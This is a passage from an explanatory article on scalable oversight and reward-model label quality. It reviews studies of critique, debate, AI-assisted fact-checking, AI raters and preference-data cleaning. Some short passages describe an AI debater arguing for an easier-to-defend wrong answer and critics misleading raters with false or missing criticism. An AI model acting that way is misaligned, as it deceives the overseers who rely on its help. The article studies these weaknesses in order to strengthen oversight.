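If checking a critique is easier than writing one, checking a critique of a critique might be easier still. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 32 graduates and multiple-choice questions from Chinese mathematics and English exams. The graduates first answered alone. The next stage showed them two solutions by a model, the one after added two critiques of those solutions, and the last added two critiques of the critiques.

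The models were versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The smaller one had seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), which was small even then. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Exam and model size | Model's solutions | Person alone | With two solutions | With critiques | With critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7 billion | 46.1% | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
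| Mathematics, 72 billion | 63.3% | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, 7 billion | 52.3% | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, 72 billion | 65.6% | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

In every row, people who saw two solutions were more accurate than the model's own solutions. The critiques improved accuracy much less. The percentages are consistent with 64 questions per row, so the improvement from 53.1% to 56.3% is only two questions. Over all four rows, accuracy was 62.1% with two solutions, 64.5% with critiques and 64.1% with critiques of critiques.

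Wen and colleagues also made the task easier by removing questions that the model always got right or always got wrong. If a model makes the same mistake every time, comparing two of its solutions won't expose it. In a separate test using only models, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 reached the right answer 55.5% of the time when one of the two solutions was right, but only 1.1% of the time when both were wrong.

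When people wrote all the solutions and critiques, accuracy on easier mathematics questions rose from 66.3% for individual answers to 90.6% for critiques of critiques. A majority vote among separate answers, with about the same total effort, reached 81.8%, so much of the gain came from using more people's work. The remaining gain of about nine points is a better estimate of what the critiques contributed.

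### When the help is wrong

The main objection to all these methods is that raters who can't judge an output alone may not be able to judge the help either. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 192 people and difficult questions on law, medicine and Lojban. Participants discussed the questions with a model that they knew was usually but not always right. Its initial answers were right 75% of the time. After the discussion, participants were right 71% of the time, so they would have done better by always accepting the model's initial answer.

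Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them less inclined to defer to the model. The conversation multiplied the odds they gave to its initial answer by about 2.9 on average, compared with five for the others. They were also more accurate when the model was wrong, which suggests less over-reliance, although the researchers hadn't planned that analysis. Their overall accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, but the planned test found no significant benefit. The probabilities they gave matched the right answers less closely.

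Debate also depends on the true side being easier to argue. *FindTheFlaws* describes how this condition could fail when a model recognises the right answer from many small clues that it can't explain. The debater might then do better by choosing an answer that is easier to defend. Report B is easier to defend because "admissions fell by a third" fits into a 100-word turn, while report A's careful conclusion takes longer to justify.

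A critic can also make raters' errors more alike. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may remove some human biases but introduce new ones that are consistent across labels. If every rater sees the same false criticism of report A, they may all wrongly choose B, and a majority vote won't correct the mistake. Giving raters critiques from different models would reduce this risk, provided the models don't make the same mistakes.

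Missing criticism can mislead raters too. Saunders and colleagues found signs that models could recognise flawed answers but not explain what was wrong with them. If a critic makes two trivial complaints about report B but doesn't mention the error in its central claim, a rater may conclude that the claim is sound.

A project can measure both the benefit and the harm of critiques or debate by having raters judge pairs with gold labels before and after seeing them. Suppose raters choose correctly on 70 of 100 pairs on their own, and critiques then lead them to correct 18 of the 30 wrong choices but reverse six of the right ones. Accuracy rises to 82%, but the six new errors are worth checking separately. If they all come from one kind of false criticism, a model trained on these choices could learn to avoid something that was never a fault.

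## Showing raters evidence and sharing the work with AI raters

A rater who can't check a critique's conclusion may adopt it anyway. A model can instead find the sources and leave the verdict to the rater. It can also judge most outputs itself and pass only the doubtful ones to people. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested both approaches together at Google DeepMind. The combination was more accurate than either people or the AI rater alone, although much of the apparent benefit of the evidence may have come from the human raters gaining experience.

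### Fact-checking by people and by a model

The task was to decide whether individual sentences were accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and their majority verdict became the gold label.

The 475 crowdworkers in the first experiment had been screened for general competence but not for fact-checking ability. They were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote, with about five or six ratings per sentence. (The paper's appendix gives 84.7% for the majority vote.) The AI rater, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on human demonstrations of fact-checking, was right 87.7% of the time. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web for each claim, selected quotations, explained what they implied and gave a verdict.

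Jain and colleagues then divided the sentences between the two kinds of rater:

1. The AI rater judges the sentence 50 times. A program discards badly formatted runs, which leaves about 33 on average.
2. The most common verdict becomes the AI rater's answer.
3. The share of remaining runs that gave this verdict becomes its confidence, which lies between 50% and 100%.
4. If confidence is above 62%, the answer stands. Otherwise, the majority vote of the human raters replaces it.

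A sentence goes to people if 20 of 33 runs label it accurate (61% confidence), but not if 21 do (64%).

This rule sent people 280 sentences, or 15% of the total. On those, the AI rater was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Overall accuracy rose from 87.7% to 89.3%, as simple arithmetic predicts:

gain = share sent to people × (human accuracy on those cases − AI accuracy on those cases)

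Here that is 0.146 × 10.8, or about 1.6 percentage points.

The rule works only if the AI rater is wrong more often when its confidence is low, and if people's errors differ from the AI rater's. In this study the AI rater's confidence was fairly well calibrated, meaning it roughly matched the share of correct answers, but routing doesn't require calibration. On the 280 sentences, the AI rater's accuracy was 27 points below its overall accuracy, while the human majority's was only nine points below its own. If people had struggled as much as the AI rater with these sentences, routing would have gained nothing.

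Routing doesn't catch errors that the AI rater makes consistently. The published percentages imply about 236 errors, of which about 125 were in sentences that no person saw. Even perfect human judgments on the 280 sentences that people did see would have raised accuracy only to about 93.5%. If the AI rater misread the nitrogen dioxide study in the same way on every run, its confidence in report B's central claim would be 100%. A project could also send people a random sample of the high-confidence cases. This would correct few of these errors but would show how common they are.

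The 89.3% is also slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy. Other thresholds below 74% also beat the AI rater alone, so the gain doesn't depend on choosing exactly 62%. However, nobody tested the rule on new sentences.

### What the rater should see

The next experiment showed people parts of the AI rater's work on the low-confidence sentences. This was a hard test of assistance because the AI rater was less accurate on these sentences than the people it was meant to help. One group of raters worked alone, and nine others each saw a different display. The groups averaged 72 people. The table shows individual accuracy for five of the ten groups, split by whether the AI rater's verdict was right.

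| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI rater right | AI rater wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two opposing cases, each with a verdict | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

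The 45% is an estimate from the other figures in its row. Raters who saw the AI rater's reasoning and verdict did very well when the AI rater was right, but much worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong. This over-reliance almost cancelled the benefit. A verdict with a confidence score also caused over-reliance, even without the reasoning. A verdict alone also lowered accuracy when the AI rater was wrong, but not by a statistically significant amount. Every display carried warnings that the information could mislead, but these evidently didn't prevent over-reliance.

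Quoted evidence was the only form of help that improved accuracy when the AI rater was right without reducing it when the AI rater was wrong. A likely reason is that an AI rater can quote useful sources and still reach the wrong verdict. A human rater who reads a quoted passage about nitrogen dioxide can notice that it doesn't mention hospital admissions, even if the AI rater didn't. The display with two opposing cases, a one-round form of debate, avoided over-reliance but didn't help. It contained twice as much text as any other display, and many raters may have ignored it.

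The evidence for this advantage is fairly weak. The improvement from 67.3% to 73.3% had a p-value of 0.023, but the researchers compared nine displays with the unassisted group. If none of them had an effect, nine independent tests would still produce at least one result that strong about 19% of the time. The harm from reasoning and verdicts is better established, with p-values below 0.001.

Paying raters more for accuracy didn't prevent over-reliance. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus that doubled their hourly pay if they were right at least 80% of the time. With the bonus, unassisted raters' accuracy on the sentences the AI rater had got wrong was 67.1% instead of 61.4%, but their overall accuracy didn't clearly improve. Raters who saw reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse on those sentences than unassisted raters with the same bonus.

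### When raters gain experience

Combining routing with evidence produced the study's best result, 91.3%. To collect enough ratings for a majority vote, the researchers opened another round with evidence to all previous participants. The majority was right on 84.5% of the 280 low-confidence sentences.

The raters in that round had more practice than those in the unassisted first round, which produced the 89.3%. Practice could explain some of the two-point difference, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge. A later wave offers a fairer comparison, because the assisted and unassisted raters came from the same pool at the same time. By then, unassisted individuals were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%.

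| Human ratings used for low-confidence sentences, later wave | Overall accuracy with routing |
|---|---|
| Unassisted | 90.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 90.5% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 89.3% |
| The same, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 88.9% |

Evidence no longer made a measurable difference. The fullest display lowered individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% without help to 70.0%. When the display omitted the confidence score, the drop wasn't statistically significant.

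Jain and colleagues conclude that a project has to keep adapting its assistance as raters improve. Careful people may also have been more likely to return for later rounds, which would affect these averages in the same way as practice. Either way, a display that helped new raters could be holding back the project's raters six months later. Comparing them with a small group that always works without help would show whether this is happening.

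### Routing preferences instead of facts

Every sentence in that study was supposed to be either accurate or inaccurate, and a good source could often show which. Most preferences can't be checked so directly. Evidence can show that report B misdescribes a study, but not whether an official would prefer a summary box or a fuller discussion of the uncertainty.

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, tried to identify unreliable verdicts on both kinds of question. They used panels of AI raters and calculated a risk score for each majority verdict without any human labels. The score combines three warning signs: the panel is close to evenly split, a model's confidence conflicts with what the other models' answers predict, or the verdict is likely to shift when someone swaps the order of the answers or changes the rubric. Each sign becomes a percentile z between 0 and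 1, relative to other items, and

risk = 1 − [(1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)(1 − z₃)]^(1/3)

One strong warning raises the risk score more than it would raise an ordinary average. Percentiles of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5 give a risk of 0.71, while their average is 0.63.

| Test | Panel's error rate | Lowest-risk half | Highest-risk half |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 23.0% | 6.2% | About 40% |
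| Chatbot Arena (human votes between answers) | 34.3% | 19.5% | About 49% |

The last column follows from the other two. The score clearly identifies riskier verdicts, but the best of four simpler measures already reduced the error in the low-risk half of the Arena votes to 22.2%.

For the Arena votes, an "error" means that the panel disagreed with a human choice. In the high-risk half, the panel predicted those choices no better than a coin toss. People may have known something that the models missed, or the answers may have been so close that the human choice was nearly arbitrary. If the answers were that close, a second person's label would be nearly arbitrary too. A project can check by having two people independently judge some of the high-risk pairs. If they agree little more often than chance, it is probably better to record ties than to force a winner.

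### Combining human and AI preference labels

In *RLTHF* (2025), a language model labels every preference pair, and the developer trains a reward model on those labels. The reward model's scores help identify the labels most likely to be wrong, and people correct them over several rounds. The aim is to match the quality of fully human-labelled data with less than half the human effort. But this treats human labels as the standard. If the language model chose report A and most people would choose B, the method would count a change to B as a correction.

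Human labels can also guide AI raters without replacing their verdicts. The *Skywork-Reward-V2* project trained a reward model on AI labels and tested it on labels from people who could use search engines and language models. Where the model failed, the project searched for similar unlabelled pairs and gave them to AI raters, along with examples of how people had judged comparable cases. After eight rounds, automatic checks and AI raters processed tens of millions more pairs without further human labelling.

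In a one-round test, *Skywork-Reward-V2* compared ways of filtering additional training data. Filtering by AI raters alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3 points. Showing the AI raters similar human-labelled examples raised the score 0.9 points above what they achieved without them. The AI raters date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap between AI and human filtering may be smaller with current models.

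A second test varied what the same human raters could use:

| What human raters had | Gain in reward model's score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 0.4 |
| The same, with notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 1.1 |
| The full procedure, with search engines and AI tools | 3.2 |

The three sets of pairs were different, and reward models trained on them had already varied by up to 0.6 points before the test, so the first gain may not be real. The last gain is larger and harder to dismiss. It suggests that human labels are much more useful when raters can check facts and run code, although the full procedure also added stricter rules and AI opinions, and the test can't separate the effects of these changes.

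### AI raters' own consistency

An AI rater can give different verdicts on the same pair because its output is partly random. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three open-weight models three times each on 761 comparisons of chatbot conversations. The most consistent model, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the comparisons. Two of its runs would therefore agree, on average, at most about 74% of the time. That is not far above the 68% rate at which chatbot users repeated their preferences after three days, though the material was different.

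All three models were more consistent when they judged whether a summary matched its source. On this task, Haldar and Hockenmaier also compared three ways of using the models. Accuracy here gives equal weight to summaries that match their source and summaries that don't.

| Model | One run, on average | Majority of three runs | Randomness switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
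| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

They conclude that switching off randomness harms performance. The losses are only 0.2 to 0.7 points, about as large as the normal variation between runs or smaller, so it is safer to conclude that switching it off makes a model repeatable without making it more accurate. Switching off randomness also removes useful information. The fact-checking study's confidence score was just the AI rater's agreement with itself over many runs, and a model that always gives the same answer can't provide such a score.

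Adding runs or models doesn't remove errors that they all share. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 models checked the validity of other models' outputs, and all 14 missed the same 26% of invalid labels, so even requiring unanimous approval would not have caught them.

### How developers divide the work

*Llama 2* (2023) used human raters for its preference labels. They wrote prompts and chose between two answers, producing over a million comparisons in weekly batches as the model improved. In 2025, the Skywork project started with 40 million pairs and trained its main reward models on 26 million. People labelled a comparatively small set, mainly to test the reward model and guide the AI raters. In 2026, Lv and colleagues also combined human comparisons with an AI rater's judgments to train a model that writes rubrics.

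It is harder to tell how the leading laboratories divide the work between people and AI raters in 2026. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind say that current practice uses human input to train AI raters and human judgments to evaluate them. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 has a section of less than a page on crowd workers, so people evidently still play some part. Neither fact shows what share of preference labels comes from people. If human preference data is a competitive advantage, as Lambert reports, laboratories have a reason to keep that share secret.

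### Checking AI raters against people

Developers usually decide whether an AI rater is good enough by measuring how often it agrees with human labels. This is circular if they turned to AI raters because the human labels were unreliable. Haldar and Hockenmaier ask what high agreement with people means when the AI rater's own ratings are often inconsistent and nobody has measured whether the people's ratings are too.

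The circularity can lead a developer to choose the worse AI rater. Suppose the human labels are right 80% of the time. One AI rater is right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent of the human ones, so it matches 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the labels. Another makes the same mistakes as the human raters. It is right 80% of the time but matches every label, so it scores higher on the usual test.

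Ambiguous questions can have a similar effect even if nobody makes a mistake. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) considers raters who think both "yes" and "no" are reasonable answers but have to pick one. If people tend to pick "yes" and an AI rater tends to pick "no", they appear to disagree even though they see the case the same way. In a test of how well five commercial models judge toxic comments, standard validation selected a model that performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for this ambiguity.

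Guerdan and colleagues propose that raters mark every answer they consider reasonable. For reports A and B, this would separate people who could accept either from people who firmly prefer one. It wouldn't help with raters who never opened the study, since they might confidently mark only B.

Another reply is to measure the AI rater's errors and correct for them. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds two error rates into its estimates instead of treating AI verdicts as the truth. The simplest version of this idea is a standard formula:

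true share of sound outputs = (share passed − f) / (t − f)

where t is the share of sound outputs that the AI rater passes and f is the share of faulty ones that it passes. If it passes 70% of all reports, with t at 90% and f at 30%, the true share of sound reports is about 67%. This corrects an average over many reports but not the label on any one of them. The values of t and f also have to come from somewhere. If the people who supply them overlook the same faults as the AI rater, f will be too low and the corrected figure too high.

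Ba and colleagues calculate risk without human labels, and report that their score finds some errors on which the panel largely agrees. But their model estimates what the panel collectively prefers, which they distinguish from what is correct. An error that every model makes, whatever the order of the answers or the wording of the rubric, would still get a low risk score.

Jain and colleagues add that people are by definition more accurate than AI about what people prefer. This is convincing when users judge answers to their own requests. It is less so for a paid rater who has to guess what a health official needs, or for one who prefers report B only because they don't know that its central claim is false.

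The most direct reply is to check the AI rater against a small set of gold labels instead, as the DeepMind study did. Jain and colleagues expect such labels to become harder to collect as models improve, and doubt that good ones exist for some subjects, such as moral reasoning.

These careful labels should cover cases where people and the AI rater agree, as well as those where they differ. Suppose they agree on 80 of 100 pairs of reports, but are both wrong on 12 of those 80. A specialist who reviews only the 20 disagreements will find none of the 12, while one who reviews 20 of the agreed pairs at random will find about three.

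## Checking a preference dataset before training on it

No specialist can review 10,000 pairs of long reports, but several quicker checks together can show how far a project can trust its labels. The project has to plan most of these checks before it starts collecting labels. For example, it has to randomise the order of the two reports in each pair before raters read them.

### Seven checks

| Check, in order | Detects | Misses | If it fails |
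|---|---|---|---|
| Run a pilot on about 50 pairs with gold labels | Unclear instructions, unsuitable raters, too little time | Rare errors, and fatigue that sets in later | Change the task before paying for the rest |
| Repeat some pairs days later | Guessing and unstable preferences | Mistakes that a rater makes every time | Ask a narrower question, or give slight preferences less weight |
| Swap left and right | Choices that depend on position | Any bias towards the report itself | Keep the order random and shorten sessions |
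| Reword some prompts | Choices that depend on phrasing | Raters who misread the question in the same way every time | Agree on what the question means, then fix the wording |
| Plant known errors | Raters who overlook that kind of error | Kinds of error that nobody planted | Give raters the sources, more time or a specialist |
| Collect several labels on a subset | Disagreement between raters | Errors that most raters share | Find out whether they disagree about facts, values or instructions |
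| Split the results by length and topic | Problems that an overall average hides | Whether a preference for length is a mistake | Compare long and short versions of sound reports, and recruit for weak topics |

A pilot of 50 pairs can reveal only serious problems. If raters choose correctly on 35 of the pairs, their accuracy is 70%, give or take 13 points.

Repeating the same pairs for every rater makes their consistency easier to compare. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a dataset of people's preferences about robot behaviour, repeats the same 20 of its 1,800 scenarios for all participants, so nobody looks less consistent just because they got harder ones. Twenty repeats still measure each rater's consistency only roughly. A rater who makes the same choice 80% of the time in the long run could easily score 65% or 95%.

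A reworded question should keep its original meaning. For example, "Do low-emission zones reduce hospital admissions for asthma?" and "Do fewer people go to hospital with asthma once a city has a low-emission zone?" call for the same report. Asking a dozen raters to explain their choices might also reveal those who always misread the question in the same way, which a consistency test cannot do.

Planted errors are the only check after the pilot that measures accuracy. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) used pairs of long factual answers, with one to three wrong names, numbers or dates added to one answer and any obvious errors corrected in the other. Three raters judged every pair. On average, they called 18% of the pairs ties, and when they picked a winner, they picked the more accurate answer 76.8% of the time. They therefore chose the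 more accurate answer in only about 63% of all judgments, although a web search could have caught most errors of this kind.

An error planted to test raters has to be serious enough to decide the comparison. Otherwise, a rater who notices it may reasonably prefer the flawed report anyway. *FindTheFlaws*, by Recchia and colleagues, collects solutions with errors serious enough to make the final conclusion wrong. For some of them, a model introduced the flaw, and experts then reviewed it and sometimes rewrote it. This takes less work than writing each error from scratch. Contractors similarly started from existing code when they inserted bugs to train CriticGPT. Hosking and colleagues used an easier test, including some outputs that answered a different request. Such tests catch raters who don't read the outputs, but they miss raters who read them without looking anything up.

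Human raters have to supply the extra labels on the subset, because reward models are poor at identifying the pairs people disagree about. According to *Diverging Preferences* (2024), the gap between a reward model's scores for the two outputs is about as large when raters disagree as when they agree.

### Ten thousand comparisons of long reports

A hypothetical project pays $10 each for 10,000 comparisons and places the reports left or right at random. After a week, its raters repeat 500 of the comparisons: 200 unchanged, 150 with the reports swapped and 150 with the prompt reworded. Two extra raters judge each of another 500 pairs. Editors also prepare 200 new pairs, tossing a coin to decide which report in each pair gets a serious error. The checks add 1,700 judgments, which cost $17,000, plus the editors' time.

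| Check | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Same pair again | Same choice in 164 of 200 (82%) | Each judgment matches the rater's settled preference about 90% of the time |
| Reports swapped | Same choice in 120 of 150 (80%) | No clear effect of position |
| Prompt reworded | Same choice in 117 of 150 (78%) | No clear effect of wording |
| Position, all comparisons | Left report wins 5,060 of 10,000 | Within the range of chance, which is 5,000 give or take 100 |
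| Extra labels | Two raters agree on 73% of pairs | About 84% accuracy, if errors are independent |
| Planted errors | Sound report wins 120 of 200 (60%) | Raters miss most of these errors |

The fourth row is a much better test of position than the second, and it requires no extra labels. With random placement, every label in the dataset can be used to test for a position effect, whereas groups of 150 and 200 repeats would reveal only gaps of at least eight or nine points. Random placement also prevents a preference for the left-hand report from favouring any particular kind of report, so that preference adds random error at worst.

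The dataset looks healthy until the check with planted errors. Raters chose the sound report in 60% of those pairs, with a margin of about 7 points either way, which is far below the 84% that the agreement rate suggested. A coin flip decided which report to damage, so raters who notice nothing should choose the sound one half the time. If raters who notice the error always choose the sound report, and the rest split evenly, they notice it in only 20% of pairs (between 6% and 34%, given the margin). The labels on the other 80% carry no information about accuracy.

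Splitting the same 200 pairs by whether the shorter or longer report has the error could explain part of the result. Suppose raters chose the sound report in 75 of the 100 pairs where the shorter report had the error, but in only 45 of the 100 where the longer one did. They then picked the longer report in 130 of the 200 pairs and the sound report in 120, so length predicted their choices better than soundness did. Raters may have been right to prefer some longer reports for being more complete, but not those with an error that should have decided the comparison.

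Splitting the results by topic requires larger groups. With 20 topics, each would contain ten planted pairs, and a 60% result would have a margin of error of 30 percentage points. Using four broad topics would reduce the margin to 14 points.

The project also needs an estimate of how many ordinary pairs contain errors like the planted ones, which a specialist could get by reading 100 pairs at random. If 15 of them had such an error in one report, about 1,500 of the 10,000 pairs would, and raters would have preferred the unsound report in around 600 of those. The planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, since an edited number can clash with the text around it.

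The project could still use the 10,000 labels to train for clarity and usefulness, which raters may have judged well. It could get information about accuracy from other sources, such as specialists or raters who see quoted evidence. It should keep the planted pairs out of training so that it can later use them to test the reward model.

### How many judgments a comparison needs

The planted-error test asks whether raters do better than a coin toss. A developer who wants to know whether people prefer a new model to an old one faces the same statistical problem. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, a preprint by the independent researcher Wilson Lee, gives a formula for the number of judgments required:

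n ≈ 2.63 / δ²

Here δ is the true preference rate minus one half, and n is the number of judgments that aren't ties. With n such judgments, a project has a 90% chance of detecting the preference at the usual 5% significance level.

The constant comes from two requirements. If raters have no preference, the share that picks one side varies around one half with a standard error of 1/(2√n). A test at the 5% level reports a difference when the observed share is more than 1.960 standard errors from one half. For the share to pass that line 90% of the time, the true rate has to be another 1.282 standard errors beyond it. So

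δ = (1.960 + 1.282) / (2√n), which gives n = 3.242² / (4δ²) = 2.63 / δ²

Halving the difference therefore quadruples the number of judgments. The costs below assume $25 per judgment, which is what Hwang and colleagues spent on experts for each set of three reports.

| True preference rate | δ | Judgments needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.05 | 1,052 | $26,300 |
| 56% | 0.06 | 731 | $18,300 |
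| 57.2% | 0.072 | 507 | $12,700 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 263 | $6,600 |
| 70% | 0.20 | 66 | $1,700 |

Showing experts two reports instead of three might reduce the $18,000 for a 56% preference to about $12,000, if their time falls in proportion.

The preprint's opening summary could lead a reader to plan for too many judgments. It reports that 17.6% of the model pairs in Chatbot Arena data (only six of 34) have margins of 0.10 or less, "implying" at least 500 judgments, but the formula gives 263 at 0.10. The 500 comes from the group's median margin, 0.072, so about half of the six pairs would need fewer.

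Lee recommends estimating δ from a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive judgments, and gives an example in which 56% of 50 judgments favour one model. A pilot that small can't establish how many judgments the project needs, because its 95% interval runs from about 42% to 70%. The project might need fewer than 70 judgments, or there might be no preference to find. It is safer to decide beforehand what difference would matter, and to use the pilot only to rule out hopeless plans.

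Solving the formula for δ gives 1.62/√n, the smallest δ that n judgments can reliably detect. With 200 planted pairs, a project can reliably distinguish an accuracy of about 61.5% from guessing. When a study finds no difference, the smallest detectable δ shows how large a difference it could have missed. The formula doesn't show how many labels it takes to train a good reward model.

### What more labels can't fix

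The formula assumes independent judgments. If every pair of judgments has correlation ρ, any number of labels is equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent ones, the same limit that applies to extra criteria on a long form. With a correlation of 0.01, a million labels are equivalent to at most 100 independent ones. Lee calculates that detecting a 55% preference takes 1,174 judgments instead of 1,051 if the correlation is 0.0001, and that no number of judgments is enough if it is 0.001.

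These are worst cases, because they treat all the judgments as one correlated group. Lee also found almost no correlation between Arena votes on the same prompt, but few of those votes shared a prompt, so the test had little chance of detecting any.

Unlike correlation, which makes an estimate less precise, a mistake that raters share biases it. If polish leads raters to choose the less accurate system's report 56% of the time, then 731 judgments have a 90% chance of producing a statistically significant result in that system's favor, and another 10,000 would make that result nearly certain.

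Having nine raters judge each of the 200 planted pairs can show which problem a project has. If most votes are split, the majority can be right more often than one rater (on 73% of pairs instead of 60%, if errors are independent and all pairs are equally hard). If most votes are unanimous, the raters share the same mistakes, and the project needs better information instead of more raters.

### Removing contested pairs

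Deleting the suspect labels these checks find can remove a large share of the data. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only 30% of its original preference judgments after dropping unreliable answers, ties and slight preferences, so its reward model's 72.8% accuracy applies only to clear preferences.

The most direct test of whether this helps is in *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the development of a social chatbot for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Three raters judged which response in each pair was more engaging. The researchers then trained reward models on different versions of the same data and measured how often each model predicted the raters' choices.

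| Training labels | Accuracy on pairs with unanimous raters | Accuracy on single labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1% | 59.1% |
| Only pairs with unanimous raters | 72.9% | 60.6% |
| All three labels, including conflicting ones | 72.1% | 61.5% |
| One label per pair, chosen at random | 72.5% | 60.7% |

Identifying contested pairs took three labels per pair, but removing them made little difference. Agreement mattered more in the test set, where single labels were so noisy that they almost hid the benefit of training. Money for extra labels is therefore better spent on test pairs first. The test measured only how well a model predicts what raters find engaging, and the researchers warn that factual tasks may need stricter agreement.

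Keeping only high-agreement pairs can also unintentionally change which qualities a reward model learns. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 comparisons between short summaries. The set with a mixture of high and low agreement produced the most accurate model, and the set with the lowest agreement produced the least accurate. However, the test pairs were a random sample, which favoured training sets with a similar mixture. On news summaries, the high-agreement model's scores correlated more strongly with expert ratings of factual consistency (0.75, compared with 0.35 for the mixed model), while the mixed model's scores correlated more strongly with expert ratings of relevance (0.74, compared with 0.51).

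Some filters use reward models to find bad labels. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) ranked comparisons by how strongly reward models supported the human choice, then trained a new model on each tenth of the data. Models trained on the bottom fifth did worse than chance on held-out labels, and those trained on the next fifth did about as well as chance. The researchers call the labels in the bottom fifth incorrect, but the test shows only that they contradict the rest of the dataset. If most raters prefer polished reports like B, the filter will delete the correct labels from the few raters who opened the study and chose A, because those labels will fall in the bottom fifth.

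In the broadest comparison, *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) applied 13 cleaning methods to four datasets, trained a small language model directly on the results and scored its outputs with a separate reward model. The best method flagged a pair when most of six public reward models disagreed with the pair's label.

| Dataset | No cleaning | Flagged pairs removed | Flagged labels reversed |
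|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removing the flagged pairs always worked better than reversing their labels. Yeh and Li read 50 flagged pairs from HelpSteer2 and found many poor prompts, such as bare greetings and vague questions, which reversing a label can't fix. Some of the flagged labels were also correct.

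The gains are uncertain. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing only the pairs that all six models flagged lowered the score to 3.27, but removing a larger set that included those pairs raised it to 8.48. Label quality alone can't easily explain this difference, so chance variation between training runs may be large. Yeh and Li say that removing 20% to 30% of pairs works best, but by this score 10% was best in four of the eight cases where they varied the rate. Reward models also both cleaned the data and scored the results, so a bias they share would look like an improvement. Yeh and Li acknowledge that without known correct labels, they can't tell how many bad labels each method caught or how many good ones it removed.

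Reversing labels may work when the filter is accurate. *Skywork-Reward-V2* had people check labels that its filters had reversed. They agreed with 92% of the reversals made by a pair of its newer reward models, but only 57% of those made by an older one.

### Removing inconsistent raters

Dropping whole raters has a similar effect, because it changes whose judgments are counted. Dropping raters reversed many majority verdicts in the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues studied.

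This kind of filter can also remove many people. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) asked 60 crowdworkers to estimate the probability of preferring X to Y and, separately, of preferring Y to X. It excluded anyone whose two answers added up to more than 1.1 on any of four pairs, which left 29 people. The measured preferences became stronger, as one would expect after removing people who gave inconsistent answers, but that doesn't necessarily make them more accurate.

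Inconsistency is a particularly poor reason to exclude raters when checking takes effort. Suppose one rater always picks the polished report, and another opens the sources half the time. On pairs like A and B, the first makes the same wrong choice every time, while the second chooses A half the time and so repeats a choice on only 50% of occasions. A project that drops inconsistent raters would lose the only one who ever chose A. *RobotEQ 3.0* weights raters by consistency instead of excluding them, which loses less information but still gives the first rater more weight than the second.

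Results on planted errors are a better guide, but a handful of pairs per rater is too few. If 20 raters each judge ten of the 200 planted pairs, and each rater has a 60% chance of getting any pair right, about one in six will get four or fewer right by chance. A low score is a reason to show the rater what they missed and test them again.

To test a filter before relying on it, a project can train one reward model on the full dataset, another on the filtered data and a third on a random subset of the same size as the filtered data. The third model shows how much of any change comes from having less data. All three score the planted pairs and any other pairs with gold labels. If the model trained on filtered data predicts raters' choices better but still scores damaged reports above intact ones, the filter has made the labels more uniform without making them more accurate.

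## How rater errors enter the reward model

Random rater errors shrink the gap between a reward model's scores for better and worse outputs, but the better output usually still scores higher. When most raters overlook the same flaw, the model can learn to score the worse output higher, and more labels then reinforce that wrong ranking. Most published fixes address random errors.

### What random error does to a score

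Suppose careful raters would prefer report A with probability p, and each label then flips with probability ε because someone clicks the wrong button or loses track. A wins a label if the rater prefers A and the label survives, or if the rater prefers B and the label flips:

observed rate = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

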